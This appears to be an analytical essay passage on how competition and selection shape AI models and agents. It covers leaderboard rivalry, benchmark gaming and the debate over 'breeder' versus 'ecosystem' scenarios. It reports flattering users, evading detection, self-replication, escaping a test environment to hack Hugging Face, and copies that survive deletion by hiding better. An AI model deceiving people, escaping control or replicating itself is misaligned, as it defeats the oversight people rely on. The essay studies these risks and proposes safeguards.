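- In Darwinian evolution, each lineage's behaviour is fixed, and the better-adapted lineages grow faster.
- In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn, and their offspring inherit the improvement.
- In agent-directed evolution, individuals also generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best.

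If learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest in the long run and Darwinian evolution is the slowest. Darwinian evolution can take arbitrarily long when the best behaviour starts out rare, because a small lineage has to grow first. Testing more variants always speeds up adaptation, though on hard problems the benefit approaches a limit.

In this model, the environment doesn't respond to what the population does. AI agents could therefore evolve much faster than animals even without adaptive rivals, because they inherit what others learned and can test many variants at once. An observer who saw agents improving quickly in a competitive market could easily overestimate how much competition contributed.

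### Rival developers as adaptive agents

Developers adapt to one another even when their models never interact. If one company releases a better coding model, its competitors may lose customers even though their own models are no worse than before. The competitors then have a reason to improve their models, which puts pressure back on the first company.

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model competition between developers as a game. Each developer divides its investment between skills such as coding and mathematics, and its payoff is its average win rate against rivals minus what it spends. Leaderboards such as LM Arena work similarly. Users choose the better of two answers from anonymous models, and the site turns these votes into ratings.

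Under such a system, the value of an improvement depends on how close the rivals are. With Elo ratings, gaining ten points raises an agent's win rate by 1.4 percentage points against an equal rival, but by only 0.5 against a rival 400 points ahead. A leader that is far ahead can therefore weaken the incentive for others to improve, much as an opponent too strong to beat weakens the training signal. In the model, diminishing returns strengthen that incentive, because a developer usually needs fewer resources to improve a weak skill than a strong one.

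Raman and colleagues examined LM Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. A developer's new model tended to improve most in the categories where its previous model had been furthest behind the best rival. Each additional 10 points of that gap was associated with an additional 4.8 points of improvement. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's lead over the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and its lead over the fiftieth shrank by 66%.

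These figures are consistent with developers racing to match each other, but a further test weakens that interpretation. The gap to a rival can be large because the developer is weak or because the rival is unusually strong. When the researchers separated these two causes, improvement was associated mainly with the developer's own weakness. A developer without rivals might also fix its worst skills first. Raman and colleagues do not claim that the leaderboard caused the pattern.

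Competition also hasn't made the models interchangeable. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 remained a relative strength or a relative weakness in every quarter. For example, Cohere's models were consistently better at creative writing than their overall ratings would suggest. In theory, competition can lead developers to specialize or to converge. In one worked example, two developers each get four times as much as their rival from investing in a different skill, and each invests only in that skill. In another, developers with very different abilities end up with nearly identical models because both compete on the same leaderboard.

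Evidence on usage also suggests that rivals don't always compete for the same users. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which apps can use hundreds of models. Demand for a new model jumped and then stabilised within a few weeks, which gives a rough idea of how quickly these users respond to a release. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly took traffic from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no obvious loss for competing companies' models. Gemini 2.0 Flash grew without visibly displacing other models. Several popular apps used a mixture of models, so they could adopt a new one without dropping another.

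The data cover only three months of early 2025 and leave out services such as ChatGPT, so they may not describe the whole market. *State of AI* (2026) reports that two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of open-model usage on OpenRouter in late 2024, but that no single model later had more than a quarter.

### How fast can a developer respond?

The lead sometimes changes hands within days. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) describes how a Google model reached the top of LM Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, on November 14, 2024. An OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model took the lead on the 21st. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 overtook Moonshot's Kimi K3 a few days after Kimi K3 came out.

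A few days is too short to develop a frontier model in response to a rival. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) mentions speculation that American laboratories keep trained models in reserve and release them when a competitor moves ahead, but no public evidence confirms it. If they do, a rival's release changes only when a model appears. Competitive pressure on model behaviour would come later, when the developer decides what to train next.

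A successful model can also stop spreading because its developer lacks the computing capacity to serve more users. Moonshot temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers for this reason after releasing Kimi K3. Differences in quality then have less effect on which models spread, as happens when animals have more offspring than their territory can support.

### Selecting for the wrong thing

Leaderboards can select for a high rating without selecting for a better model. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 versions privately on Chatbot Arena, which let some developers publish only their best result. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model and got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. If chance alone makes the ratings of identical models vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 will be rated about 20 points too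 high on average.

Developers can also train models for the style of question used on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, but the experiment shows how a shared ranking can reward developers for training models to do well on it.

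Lo and Zhao prove a general version of this problem. If agents use a faulty evaluation to choose among variants, the more variants they test, the faster they reach the wrong behaviour, even as their measured performance improves. Real-world success and failure may correct the error, but perhaps slowly.

A market can select for less accurate agents without anyone intending it. Pilgrim and colleagues simulated an arithmetic market, one version of which paid agents 100 units for any answer, whether or not it was correct, and charged them 1 unit for each token they wrote. At first the agents used about 309 tokens per answer. An agent that did so every time would lose 209 units a round and exhaust its starting balance of 1,000 in the fifth round. After 25 rounds, the agents used an average of 160 tokens, and their accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%. When the researchers removed agents at random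 instead, accuracy rose.

Prompts that led to short answers survived, and short answers were usually wrong. The agents never learned how the market paid them, so they couldn't have decided to put in less effort in response. In eight of the ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder.

This strong selection occurred with very little interaction between agents. No agent's earnings depended on the others' actions, and they competed only to be among the five most profitable agents, whose prompts the system copied. The experiment supports the idea that agents in markets can evolve harmful traits, but not the more specific idea that adaptive rivals strengthen selection pressure.

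### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks believes that competition between companies and between armed forces will favour selfish AI agents. He calls an agent selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, including humans, whether or not it intends to. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfishness and may become a dominant force in AI development.

He gives examples of traits that could help an agent spread. An agent that tells users what they want to hear may keep more of them than one that tells the truth. A company is more likely to keep an agent that is deeply embedded in its daily work than one that is easy to switch off. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it should sometimes outperform the law-abiding agent. Companies that refuse to use such agents may lose to those that use them.

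Like dishonest selling, breaking the law is profitable only if the risk of detection is low enough. Experiments such as those in *Moloch's Bargain* show that training for approval can make models less honest when the audience can't check their claims, but they don't establish that markets generally favour selfishness. Hendrycks acknowledges that international and economic coordination could prevent the competition his argument relies on.

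### Breeders and ecosystems

In the abstract of an April 2026 PNAS paper, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, while in an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They warn that selfish replication in open environments reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. For example, parasites evolved without anyone selecting for them in Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

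The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in PNAS that AI is domesticated and further from dangerous evolution than the three had claimed. He makes the argument more fully in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Even systems that rewrite their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, keep the versions that do well on tests people chose. Companies, regulators and customers mostly want obedient and helpful products, so selection favours those traits.

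Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that this comparison with domestic animals is too reassuring. Farmers breed cattle for traits such as milk yield, which don't make cattle harder to control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which might. Boudry answers that programmers have selected chess programs for playing strength for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is a weak comparison for an agent that can use a browser, write code and spend money.

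They also disagree about what happens when many people do the selecting. Anyone can modify an open model, and some will want it to hold users' attention or evade filters. Müller and his co-authors think this looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that thousands of independent farmers also produced the many breeds of dog, and that varied preferences make it less likely that all AI will evolve in one harmful direction. If someone breeds an AI to be addictive, Boudry blames the breeder's motives, as with cigarettes.

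Boudry's distinction identifies who is responsible, but it doesn't guarantee that people get the traits they want. In the market that charged by the token, people wrote the rules and controlled every copy, but accuracy still collapsed. A breeder with no bad motive can produce a harmful agent by measuring the wrong thing.

### The authors' answer

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that when the possible harm includes the collapse of society, governments should act before they are certain of the danger. They add three more specific points:

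- People can judge complex AI systems only by how they behave, and tests of behaviour may miss rare but catastrophic failures.
- Deception could give AI systems leverage over people, which might help them gain the ability to reproduce with heritable variation.
- In experiments, AI systems have already replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws.

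Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this self-replication didn't arise through evolution. They cite it because it could allow evolution to begin outside human control.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that excessive caution also does harm, and gives opposition to nuclear power as an example. He accepts that developers increasingly judge AI by its behaviour alone, but points out that dog breeders did the same for millennia. He also argues that a deployed language model gains nothing from deceiving people, because its future spread doesn't depend on it.

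The claim about deception is too strong. If users prefer an assistant that flatters them, and its developer bases the next version on it, flattery has affected which model was developed further. Selection requires that behaviour affect which models spread, but it doesn't require the model to want anything. Boudry has a stronger argument when he says that developers often discourage deception by retraining models that they catch deceiving people.

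The two sides agree on the most practical question, whether to release self-replicating agents. Boudry supports a ban, and expects that some agents will eventually escape or that someone will release them deliberately. Readers commenting on his essay raised the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The incident is evidence that agents can escape human control, but to evolve outside it they would also have to leave varied copies that spread at different rates over many generations.

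### Interaction, replication and control

Much of this dispute concerns human control rather than interaction between agents. Even a company with one model and no competitors would face the problem of whether tests can detect rare failures. Self-replication doesn't require rivals either. If an escaped agent made imperfect copies of itself, those that needed less computing power might spread faster even if the copies never encountered one another.

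Interaction between agents matters more to Hendrycks's prediction, in which one company's use of a ruthless agent pushes others to follow. It also explains much of the behaviour that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear in ecosystems, since parasites and cheats need others to exploit. In both cases a trait's success depends on what the other agents do, as it did for hawks and doves.

Attempts to remove escaped agents could also select for those that hide better. Suppose a security sweep deletes 99% of ordinary copies but only half the copies of a rare variant that hides better, and all the survivors then multiply at the same rate. If the variant starts as one copy in a thousand, it makes up about 5% of the population after one sweep and 71% after two. Müller and his co-authors compare this to antibiotics, which select for resistant bacteria unless they kill all the bacteria. Boudry accepts the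 comparison but expects an arms race without a permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

Rival developers might intensify selection in an ordinary market, so the hypothesis of Hammond and colleagues could be true even if AI never escapes the control of the people who select it. Uncontrolled replication could also be dangerous without any added selection pressure from adaptive rivals.

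### Measurable thresholds

Regulators can't apply different rules to breeder and ecosystem settings unless they can tell when one is turning into the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that they assess five properties of an AI system together with the tools and services around it:

- whether it can replicate or start new instances on its own
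- whether its prompts, memories, tools, code or other features persist in later versions
- whether it has ways to vary, such as fine-tuning, merging or modifying itself
- what selects among the variants, such as rewards, user engagement, sales or success at avoiding detection
- what it can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers, robots or an organisation's internal processes

They would allow a system to be released only under explicit conditions. For example, an agent could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, and its developer would have to be able to revoke each variant and would have to show in advance that it shuts down when told to.

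Most of these conditions are yes-or-no rules. Rana and Singh don't specify how much variation or heredity would be too much, or how to combine the five properties into one assessment. Many ordinary products already have several of these properties. An office assistant, for example, may keep memories, receive regular updates and compete for customers while its developer controls every copy. Autonomous replication therefore probably deserves more weight than the other properties.

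They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records showing which prompts, memories, tools and model changes each version inherited. These records, combined with data on behaviour and use, could show whether a trait spread because agents with it left more descendants or because developers kept adding it to new versions. Researchers could then compare agents that deal mainly with other adaptive agents, such as automated negotiators, with similar agents that work alone.
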